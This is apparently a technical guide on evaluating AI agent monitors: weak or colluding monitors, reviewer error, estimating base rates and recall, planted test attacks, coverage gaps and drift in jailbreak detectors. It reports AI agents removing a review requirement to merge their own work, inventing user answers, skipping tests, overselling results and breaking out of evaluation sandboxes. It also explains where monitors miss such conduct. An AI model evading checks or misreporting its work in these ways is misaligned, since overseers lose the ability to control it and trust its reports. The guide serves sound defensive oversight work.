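A trusted monitor may be too weak to understand what it reads. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, more capable models tended to be better auditors. Across nine models, general capability correlated with success at identifying the planted flaws (0.84) and at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones (0.59). Nine models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the view that a monitor has to understand the work to see what is wrong with it.

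However, the strongest available model may be the monitored model itself or a closely related one with the same faults. METR relied heavily on AI analysts in its Hugging Face investigation. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of these analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. METR also warned that its methods would not have protected it if the analysts had been deceptive.

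A critic raised this objection in March 2026, when OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor its coding agents. In a public discussion, the critic asked one of OpenAI's monitoring researchers what would stop a scheming model from choosing not to report itself, and added that distrust of AI systems is the whole point of monitoring them.

The researcher agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure collusion, but still favoured using mainly the most powerful models. One reason was that most of the misconduct OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or with seeming to. OpenAI also checks each transcript several times with different monitors, including older models. The critic liked combining the quality of newer models with the diversity that older ones add. Another participant doubted that older models would be cheap to run. Small versions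 of new models are cheap, but developers train them to imitate the large ones, so they may inherit the same misalignment.

The researcher's argument is convincing for over-eager agents, which often leave plain evidence that a capable reader can find, but weaker for scheming. OpenAI said it had seen no scheming, but that finding depends partly on the monitors whose trustworthiness the critic questioned. Older models are a reasonable safeguard if they can still follow what the newer agents do. An operator can check what an old monitor adds by running it and a new one on the same test cases and counting the attacks that only the old one catches. If there are none, the old monitor adds false alarms and protects only against collusion, which this test can't measure.

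Strong models can also refuse to label transcripts, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson tried them as auditors. A different prompt might have solved this, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An operator needs a rule for refusals. With Storf and colleagues' default score of 5, for example, every refused transcript would pass unflagged at a threshold of 6. Sending refused transcripts to another model is safer.

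### What human reviewers achieve

The final stage is often a human reviewer, who also makes errors. Security operations centres, where analysts investigate alarms from many detection tools, have the longest experience of this work. In *99% False Positives*, a study of how these analysts view their alarms, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) report that analysts attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", which are alarms about real events with a legitimate explanation. Checking them is tedious and can lead to alarm burnout, in which analysts stop responding properly to alarms.

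A language-model monitor will produce many benign triggers. For example, an agent may really have deleted thousands of files, and the reviewer has to find out whether somebody asked it to. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions.

Analysts can judge familiar material fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly judged whether the alarm indicated a real problem, but they could rarely justify the decision correctly.

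Even reviewers who are 83% accurate can confirm more false flags than true ones when most flags are false. Suppose a monitor sends them 90 true flags and 1,000 false ones, and they judge 83% of each correctly. They confirm about 75 of the true flags and 170 of the false ones, so fewer than a third of the cases they confirm are malicious.

Results were much worse for people who approved an agent's commands one at a time. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them, but not what it was testing for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

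The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of this, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The monitor's rate did not change with session length.

The testers had less reason to be careful than they would on their own computers, and Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the monitor each refused. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that real users don't check closely either. They approve 97% of permission requests, which might be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. But 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

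Based on the published counts, having these testers check every command the monitor allowed would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The monitor let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the monitor's.

Reviewers can make many mistakes even with more time and better tools. Shenoy and colleagues gave 25 auditors up to 90 minutes per research project, along with the full code and logs, two AI-written audits and permission to run experiments. The auditors knew that about half the projects were sabotaged, and they estimated the probability that each one was. At a 50% threshold, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones.

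If 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates held, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. In 1,000 audits, the auditors would flag five or six of the ten sabotaged projects and about 340 honest ones, and the work would take 1,500 hours. A lower threshold doesn't help, because at 30% the auditors flagged 82% of the sabotaged cases but also 73% of the honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance.

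Several features of the study made the task hard. The saboteur was an expert who had already completed each project honestly and so knew which result to distort. The honest projects could contain unintentional mistakes, which look much like sabotage. Because the auditors expected sabotage half the time, they may have flagged more honest projects than auditors in ordinary work would. One person carried out all the attacks, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 without running any experiments, though the differences from the human auditors' AUROCs could be due to chance.

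People can still catch things that an automated system misses. Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three saboteur models, and the automated auditor alone identified only one. A human auditor who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two. The human auditor had an easier job than Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, because the monitor had already ranked the transcripts and several of them could contain evidence against the same model.

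### Plan the review queue

**Reviewers should get fewer, larger decisions.** Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may simply need changing more often, but users evidently read them. A monitor can likewise combine all the flags from one session or account into a single case, so that a reviewer judges them together instead of as 50 separate alarms.

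A reviewer should mark the passage that shows misconduct, or the instruction that makes the action legitimate. Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many correct verdicts would otherwise lack a usable reason, and a team can't use unexplained verdicts to improve a monitor. The reviewer should check claims of permission against the original instructions, since the agent's account may be wrong.

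**Serious action should wait for a second review.** In the example with 83% accuracy, a second reviewer would confirm 62 of the 75 true cases and 29 of the 170 false alarms, which raises precision from 31% to 68%. This assumes the two reviewers' errors are independent, so the second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Even then, suspending every confirmed account would wrongly punish 29 customers a day.

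The operator can test reviewers by slipping known malicious transcripts into the queue and recording how many each reviewer catches at different points in the shift. About 60 of these transcripts are enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points. If the rate drops after the fortieth case of the day, the reviewer should stop at forty, and the operator should recalculate the threshold for the smaller number of flags.

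## Measure live traffic: how often misconduct occurs and how much is missed

Once a monitor runs on real sessions, its operator can estimate the base rate instead of guessing it, and can start to find out what the monitor misses. Both depend on what counts as an event.

### Decide what counts as an event

Two teams can report different base rates of misconduct and both be correct, because they count different events. For example, a programming agent that can't get its work past a failing test might switch the test off and finish the job. Whether this is misconduct may depend on whether the user allowed it, whether the agent mentioned it, whether it switched the test back on and whether broken code reached customers. A team that counts every test switched off without permission might find one event in 50 sessions, while a team that counts only those that harmed customers might find one in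 10,000.

An operator can define misconduct by what the agent did or by what it intended. Actions and their effects usually leave evidence outside the transcript, such as a missing database or a changed permission, but intent often does not.

AISI researchers use this difference to separate two kinds of monitor. A "control monitor" is meant to prevent a particular bad outcome, so evaluators can judge it by how often that outcome occurs. A "misalignment classifier" looks for transcripts in which an agent attempts something it knows to be against its developer's rules. In one example, an agent finds a database function that doesn't check its input for malicious commands. It writes in its reasoning that this is a great opportunity to escape, then uses the function without adding a check. The remark makes the agent's intent clear, because the same code could otherwise be an honest mistake.

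This makes misalignment classifiers hard to test against determined attackers. To test a control monitor, evaluators search for attacks that cause the harm without being flagged, and a script can confirm the harm. If they search in the same way for intentional misconduct that a classifier misses, they will soon remove the incriminating reasoning from the transcripts. People then can't confidently label the transcripts that get past the classifier either. Two agents can even produce the same transcript with different intentions, for example when one fails a test because it lacks the skill and the other fails on purpose.

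The AISI researchers had trouble judging intent in their own results. They read 25 transcripts that their classifier had flagged at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary cases. Six showed intentional misconduct, five were false alarms and 14 were ambiguous. The classifier's precision was therefore 24% if the ambiguous cases count as benign and 80% if they count as malicious.

Most operators should define events by actions and permissions. They should record apparent intent in a separate field, because a careless agent and a scheming one need different remedies. Operators should not treat a flag as proof of carelessness or scheming. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its customer documentation, warns that a flag means someone needs to review the agent's actions and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

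### Two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often programming agents misbehaved in 8,600 real sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from work at Transluce, which ran the study.

The study looked for two behaviours. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. The check can be an automated test, a code review or a confirmation prompt, so "monitor" here covers more than language models that read transcripts.

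Zhang counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a code repository required an approving review before anyone could merge changes into the main version. The agent told the user "Merging now", removed the requirement, merged its own unreviewed work and restored the requirement. In another, an agent asked the user questions through a faulty tool, which returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file as decisions for other agents to follow.

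Several rules in the definitions affect the rates. A bypass still counts if the model later undoes it or tells the user about it, but not if the model had explicit permission. Cases whose severity is unclear from the transcript count as not severe.

To apply these rules to thousands of sessions, the team used a language model as a judge. Claude Fable turned a short description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts into detailed instructions, which the researchers edited. They tested the instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases the judge rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

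| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The 1.9% is about 95 sessions, and the 0.0% of 3,671 sessions is at most one after rounding. If Transluce had used the public rate to plan its own monitoring, it would have expected about 70 or more severe evasions, but it found at most one.

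Part of the gap may come from differences in how often agents had a check to evade. Many coding sessions involve no required test or review, and those sessions can't contain monitor evasion. If a fifth of the public sessions had such a check, for example, their rate would be 9.5%. An operator should report the rate among all sessions, which determines the reviewers' workload, and the rate among sessions where the misconduct was possible, which is better for comparing agents.

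A few users can also have a large effect on the measured rate. Almost half of the severe evasions in the public data came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had written explicit code review rules that the agents could violate. Many severe cases also involved the same set-up, which told an agent to coordinate other agents and not write the code itself. Without that person, the public rate might have been about 1%. A confidence interval that treats sessions as independent will therefore be too narrow. A better method is to repeatedly sample users at random with replacement, recalculate the rate for each sample, and see how much it varies.

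The two groups of sessions also differed in their tasks and models. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. The gap therefore can't show that Transluce's agents behaved better than the public ones.

We can't infer much about deliberate sabotage from these rates, because the 1.9% could include no sabotage and some of the other 98.1% could be sabotage. Many of the severe evasions came from over-eager agents, which often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient" in their reasoning. An agent that wanted to sabotage a project would have reason to leave such remarks out. The judge also needed strong evidence in the transcript to call a case severe. Zhang found that even large models have trouble detecting omissions, and the judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a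 required review.

### Correct the flag rate for false alarms and misses

A judge's flag rate differs from the base rate because the judge flags some benign sessions and misses some malicious ones. With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F, the flag rate is

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions and, for illustration, has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. The estimated base rate is (0.019 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.0%, so slightly more than half of the flagged sessions were false alarms.

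The estimate is very sensitive to the FPR when misconduct is rare. With the same flag rate and recall, it changes as follows:

| FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.45% |
| 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 1.9% | 0% |
| 2.0% | −0.11% |

The true value can't be negative, so a negative result means at least one input is wrong. Often the evaluator measured the FPR on benign sessions that were harder than the live ones.

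Even a fairly large test may not measure the FPR precisely enough. If a judge raises ten false alarms in 1,000 benign sessions, its measured FPR is 1%, but the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The base rate could then be anywhere from about 1.6% (at the lowest FPR) to 0.1% (at the highest).

The judge counted at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions as severe evasion, so its false-positive rate on those sessions was probably no more than about 0.13%. If the same limit applied to the public sessions and recall were 90%, the corrected rate would still be about 2%. But the public sessions may have contained more checks, and therefore more benign cases that looked like evasion, so the false-positive rate there could have been higher.

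There is a way to estimate the base rate without knowing the FPR. The operator has people read a random sample of the flags and measures precision, P. Since correct flags make up a share P of all flags and a share R of all malicious cases,

π = flag rate × P / R

If the flag rate is 1.9%, recall is 90%, and reviewers find that 48 of 100 flags are correct, the estimated base rate is again about 1.0%. Sampling error in the precision figure gives a range of about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is much narrower than the range from 1,000 benign sessions, and reading 100 flags is less work. The estimate still depends on recall. If recall is really 45%, the base rate is twice as high.

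The same errors can produce a false trend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring internal deployments as one way the company measures how well its models behave. Suppose the flag rate is 1.4% for a new model, down from 1.9% for the old one. With the invented error rates above, misconduct may have fallen from 1.0% of sessions to 0.45%. But it may also have stayed at 1.0% while the judge's FPR fell from 1% to 0.5%, or while its recall fell from 90% to about 40%, perhaps because the new model's misconduct is harder to detect. The flag rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

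### Precision takes hours to measure, recall can take years

The AISI researchers say that measuring precision is expensive but straightforward, because an operator only has to review flagged transcripts by hand. To measure recall directly, the operator has to find malicious transcripts among those the monitor didn't flag. The researchers point out that reading all of these, 99.9% of the total, is impractical, and that a sample would contain few cases of misconduct.

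Suppose 0.1% of a million sessions are malicious, ten times the rate in the earlier million-session example. A monitor with 80% recall flags 800 of the 1,000 malicious sessions and misses 200. If it also flags 9,200 benign sessions, 990,000 sessions remain unflagged, and about one in 5,000 of those is malicious.

If one in 5,000 unflagged sessions contains missed misconduct, a person who reads 5,000 of them at ten minutes each will spend about 830 hours and still have a 37% chance of finding no misses. Finding ten would take about 50,000 sessions, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, and would give only a rough estimate of recall.

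Finding nothing still sets a limit on the number of misses, by the same 3/n rule that applied to false alarms earlier. If a share m of unflagged sessions are misses, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance is 5%. For small m that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The next table shows what an operator could conclude about the monitor above after confirming its 800 catches and finding no misses in a sample:

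| Unflagged sessions read | Upper bound on share missed | Most misses in 990,000 | Lowest recall | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 7% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 45% | 500 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 198 | 80% | 2,500 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 50 | 94% | 10,000 |

An operator that reviews 300 random unflagged sessions and finds no misconduct has therefore shown almost nothing about recall. The bounds also assume that reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only half, each upper bound doubles.

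If a monitor with recall R has read n sessions and never flagged any sabotage, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/(nR) on the share of sessions with sabotage. After 100,000 sessions, the bound is about one in 27,000 if recall is 80%, but one in 330 if the monitor catches only 1% of careful sabotage. Choosing between these figures requires separate evidence about recall.

Random audits also reduce privacy. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, people see only the interactions that appear problematic, which the company argues limits wider human review, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Auditing unflagged sessions requires someone to read harmless ones. Some auditing of ordinary traffic still seems necessary, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitors.

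A slower, more capable model can do most of the reading. If it rereads 50,000 random unflagged sessions with an FPR of 1% and a recall of 80%, it will flag about 500 benign sessions and eight of the ten attacks the monitor missed. People then need about 85 hours to check its flags, instead of 8,300 hours to read everything. But if both models miss the same attacks, the audit will overestimate the monitor's recall.

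### Read more of the high-scoring sessions

If a monitor gives scores, the operator can audit more efficiently by reading a larger share of the sessions just below the threshold, which are more likely to be malicious than those with the lowest scores. The operator then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose that 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and 950,000 scored lower. The operator reads 2,000 from each group:

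| Score | Sessions | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 160 | about 310 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,425 |

Each miss found in the first group represents 20 sessions, because the operator read one in 20. The estimated total is 160 misses, which gives a recall of 800/960, or 83%. A simple random sample of 4,000 would probably have found one miss or none, so the operator learned much more from the same amount of reading.

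The lower group has still barely been sampled, and it could contain up to 1,425 more misses. With the 160 misses in the first group, that many would reduce recall to 34%. The method works well only if the misconduct that the monitor misses still gets a slightly raised score, but an attack written to look harmless may get the lowest possible score. The operator should therefore always sample some low-scoring traffic and report the bound for that group separately.

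### Compare the monitor with other ways of finding misconduct

Operators can find misconduct without the monitor, through user complaints, employee reports of odd behaviour, or strange network traffic noticed by security teams. They can then check how much of that misconduct the monitor also flagged.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose the monitor finds 80 confirmed events in a month, user complaints lead to 25, and 20 events appear in both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 25 events in the complaints, so its estimated recall is 80%. Dividing the 80 events it found by this recall gives an estimated total of 100.

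This takes little work, but it assumes that events found by one channel are no more likely than others to be found by the second. Usually both find the obvious ones. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of 100 obvious events and 10% of 100 subtle ones, while users notice 30% and 2%. If the channels are independent within each group, the monitor will have flagged about 27 of the 32 events that users notice. This puts its estimated recall at 85%, although it caught only 100 of the 200 events, a true recall of 50%.

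OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI argues that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It would be more informative to know how many transcripts the employees flagged and how they noticed them.

Channels that use different evidence are better. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses. A user's annoyed reply can reveal a plausible false statement that a monitor missed. But users can't react to data theft they never notice, so this channel is a poor check on recall for covert attacks.

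People sometimes find serious incidents that monitors did not. After OpenAI disclosed its first incident of agents breaking out of their test environments, Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed incidents of its own. According to The Next Web, manual audits and outside researchers found the two companies' agent breakouts, and automated detection found none of them. This record is worrying, but it can't be used to calculate the monitors' recall, because an attempt that a monitor stops early may never become a known breakout, and some of the incidents may have happened where no monitor was running.

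### Plant test events in live traffic

An operator can also measure recall by inserting synthetic attacks into real traffic and counting how many the system catches. The operator knows how many it planted, so it doesn't need to search unflagged sessions.

The planted attacks should go in before the monitor's first stage and stay in until someone escalates them or the system drops them. OpenAI and Anthropic test their internal monitoring with synthetic attacks, but GovAI notes that Anthropic has reported only how often monitors flag them. Later filters can discard a flagged attack before a person sees it. GovAI recommends that companies also publish the share of attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

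These later stages can make a large difference. In an invented example with 100 planted attacks:

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of all planted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 90% |
| Kept by the automated filter | 72 | 72% |
| Escalated by a reviewer | 54 | 54% |

A company that published only the first stage would report a recall of 90% for a system that catches 54% of attacks. With 100 attacks, the 95% interval around the 54% figure runs from about 44% to 63%.

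The operator can then estimate the number of real events. If the same system confirms 100 real events in a month, the total would be about 100/0.54, or 185. The method's weak point is its assumption that real attacks are as easy to catch as planted ones. In AISI's tests, described earlier, one monitor missed 0.2% to 23% of attacks, depending on how the evaluators produced them. An operator should plant several kinds of attack, report the results for each kind separately, and include replays of any past incidents.

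Planted attacks must not do damage, so the agents should run them in isolated copies of real systems that look ordinary to the monitor. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted sessions, to stop reviewers from suspending innocent accounts and to remove the sessions from the statistics. A few planted attacks a week are better than a hundred on one day, because reviewers who notice a sudden rise in true alarms may read more carefully than usual.

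Planting test attacks measures recall only on the kinds of attack someone thought to plant. Random audits can find unfamiliar misconduct but require a lot of reading, so an operator with a limited budget should do some of both.

### Count the traffic that the monitor never sees

All these methods can give a high recall for a monitor that sees only part of the traffic. If misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions, then

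overall recall = coverage × recall on monitored traffic

With 80% coverage and 90% recall, the operator catches 72% of malicious sessions, so the overall FNR is 28% instead of 10%.

Misconduct may be more common where nobody is monitoring. Suppose a monitor covers 99.9% of sessions, and the remaining 0.1% are a hundred times as likely to be malicious. About 9% of malicious sessions would then be unmonitored. The rate of misconduct could be higher in these sessions if unusual set-ups give agents more freedom, or if an agent or user looks for a route that avoids the monitor.

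A coverage figure also depends on which traffic it includes. In March 2026, OpenAI put its coverage of internal coding traffic at about 99.9%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) looked at a wider class of internal agent traffic. Roughly 75% to 94% of that wider class was eligible for monitoring, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026).

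Evaluations are easy to leave out of measurements of live traffic because they don't count as ordinary use. During the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The company wrote in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This implies that those guardrails weren't running during the evaluations, in which case their recall there was zero, though other monitoring may still have been on.

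To measure coverage, an operator needs a traffic record that doesn't come from the monitor, such as billing data or logs from the servers that run the model. The operator matches each session in that record with the monitor's log, and counts it as covered only if the monitor received the whole session and returned a verdict. Refusals and sessions cut short because of their length therefore count as uncovered. The operator should report coverage separately for customer products, internal coding, evaluations and experiments, because an overall average can hide a small group of powerful agents that nobody monitors.

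## Detect drift and repair the monitor

A monitor's recall and FPR can shift after they are measured, as users bring new tasks, attackers change their methods, and companies replace their models and rewrite their rules. An operator has to notice the shift, work out its cause, and repair the monitor without damaging the parts that still work.

### Where drift comes from

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of shift in malware detection, all of which also affect monitors. The inputs can change, for example when sessions get longer. The base rate can change as attacks become more or less common. The meaning of the label can change, so that the same input is benign one month and malicious the next.

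| Source of drift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tasks | A bank's staff start using a coding agent to test the bank's own defences | Inputs: more benign sessions look like attacks |
| Attackers' methods | Attackers switch from role-play prompts to instructions hidden in calendar invitations | Inputs, and often the base rate |
| New monitored model | The new version copies files to a backup folder before editing them | Inputs, and the base rate if it misbehaves more or less often |
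| New model inside the monitor | The provider updates the model behind an unchanged prompt and threshold | None of the three: the same inputs get different scores |
| New policy | The company bans agents from installing software without approval | The meaning of the label, and therefore the base rate |

A change in the base rate alone alters precision but not recall or the FPR. A new policy can change recall immediately by changing which sessions count as malicious. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 malicious sessions it reads each day. It ignores another 1,000 sessions that install unapproved software, as the current rules require. When a new policy bans these installations, the number of malicious sessions rises from 100 to 1,100 a day. The monitor still catches 90, so its recall falls from 90% to 8%.

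A new monitored model can also misbehave in ways that earlier tests did not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

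Replacing the model inside a monitor can change its scores, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports an extreme case. A pipeline used Mistral Small 3.1 to score proposals and selected the top 30%. After a switch to version 3.2, with the same prompt and threshold, 59% of the selection changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it barely distinguished between them.

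Inputs can drift even if nobody changes anything. In many models, the code that formats a request (the chat template) inserts the current date into the hidden instructions. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) trained probes to flag harmful prompts from the activations of a small Llama model. They set the threshold to give 1% false alarms under one date, then changed only the date. On dates in mid-December and mid-January, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%. False alarms were lower than on the other recent dates tested, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the monitor was improving. The result comes from one model and is an average over layers that the researchers chose afterwards.

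Several of these changes often happen together, and Barbero and colleagues warn that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error each one causes. An operator should at least log the date of every change to models, prompts, tools and policies, because a jump in flags is much easier to explain if it happens on the day of a release than if it matches no known event.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

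A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated February to December 2023.

The benign prompts come from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers built the other 3,000 from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they drew ten templates, favouring either the most popular or those gaining votes fastest, and added a harmful request to each. The changing mix of attacks is therefore partly simulated.

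Piet and colleagues trained a small language model on the first month's labelled prompts and then left it unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They also retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. Over the whole period, this cut the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels did no better. Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's attacks.

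It did not work in every set-up. The next table gives recall at an FPR of 1%:

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month of initial labels, language model frozen and only a small classifier retrained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

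In the last three rows, the detector retrained on its own labels did worse than the unretrained one. Those differences may be due to chance, because each comes from a single run and the unretrained detector's recall had a margin of error of two percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between retraining on the detector's own labels and retraining on human labels.

The study's favourable conditions also limit how far its results apply to a monitor in use. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. They covered only single messages containing general-purpose jailbreaks written for 2023 models. The 0.1% setting is based on fewer than 20 false alarms.

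About 17% of the prompts were malicious, and self-labelling depends heavily on this base rate. At 17%, over 99% of the prompts that the best detector labels malicious really are. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, then out of every million prompts the same detector flags about 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Retraining it on those labels would teach it that the harmless prompts are attacks.

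To detect new kinds of attack, the researchers built a separate method that needs no training. It checks only prompts that drew a harmful response. A language model first separates the jailbreak's wording from the harmful request. The system then combines that wording with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model. If the responses contain at least five different types of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

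This method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response, at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 81.5% of all attempts. It did much better than the self-trained detector on attacks unlike any in the training data. Among machine-generated attacks that drew a harmful response, it caught 79% of one kind and 51% of another, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained detector. Its false alarms make it better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to labelling training data. It would not help with an agent that misbehaves without a jailbreak.

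Newer research has not settled whether self-labelling would work on current traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for signs in a model's internal activations that the prompts include attacks from a new source, but it does not compare its method with the two from Piet and colleagues.

### The flag rate cannot show what changed

Operators see the flag rate every day, but they can't reliably detect drift from it on its own, because the earlier formula for it, πR + (1 − π)F, is one equation with three unknowns, the base rate (π), recall (R) and the FPR (F).

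Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1% reads a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious. It flags about 1,090. The company then releases a new monitored model, and flags rise to about 4,090 a day. The new model may be doing harmless things that look suspicious, which would raise the FPR to 0.4% and false flags from 1,000 to 4,000 a day. But the total would be the same if the FPR were still 0.1% and the number of malicious sessions had risen from 100 to about 3,400. The company should improve the monitor if the FPR has risen, but withdraw the model if there are 3,400 malicious sessions a day.

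Recall hardly affects the flag rate when attacks are rare. If this monitor stopped catching attacks altogether, its flags would fall only from 1,090 to 1,000, and lower traffic on an ordinary weekend could easily cause a bigger drop.

Now suppose that the FPR did rise, and that the operator raises the threshold until reviewers can cope again. The recall after this change is invented, but some loss is likely:

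| | Old model | New model, same threshold | New model, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False flags per day | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| True flags per day | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Attacks missed per day | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The total number of flags is back to about what it was, and four times as many attacks get through.

Reviewers' verdicts help because they separate true flags from false ones. When attacks are rare, false flags divided by total sessions is very close to the FPR. True flags divided by total sessions gives only the product of the base rate and recall, so a fall from 90 confirmed attacks a day to 60 could mean that the monitor has got worse or that there are fewer attacks.

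To tell these apart, the operator needs a separate estimate of recall, for example from attacks planted in live traffic. About 30 planted attacks before the change and 30 after it are usually enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 before and 200 after. The later attacks have to come from sessions of the new monitored model, because replaying the old model's sessions would measure recall on a model that is no longer in use.

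### Rerun a fixed reference set

A change in the monitor itself is the easiest drift to isolate. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends an "anchor set", a fixed collection of cases that people labelled before monitoring began and that nobody uses for calibration. Because the cases and labels never change, a lasting change in the scores on them must come from the monitor.

Recall and FPR on the reference set can hide changes that cancel out. If a new version catches 20 attacks that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught, recall stays the same. *RADE* (2026) therefore suggests counting the cases whose outcome differs between versions:

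D = number of cases with a different verdict ÷ number of cases

A high D shows the operator which cases to read. It is not necessarily bad, because the new verdicts may be better. Language models can also change their verdicts from one run to the next, so the operator should first run the old version twice and measure how often its verdicts differ.

The prompt has to stay fixed as well, including any date that the template inserts. When Zahran and colleagues moved the date by one day, a median of 4.3% of benchmark answers switched between right and wrong. Pinning the date for the reference run removes this noise. An extra run with today's date shows whether the date also affects the monitor in use.

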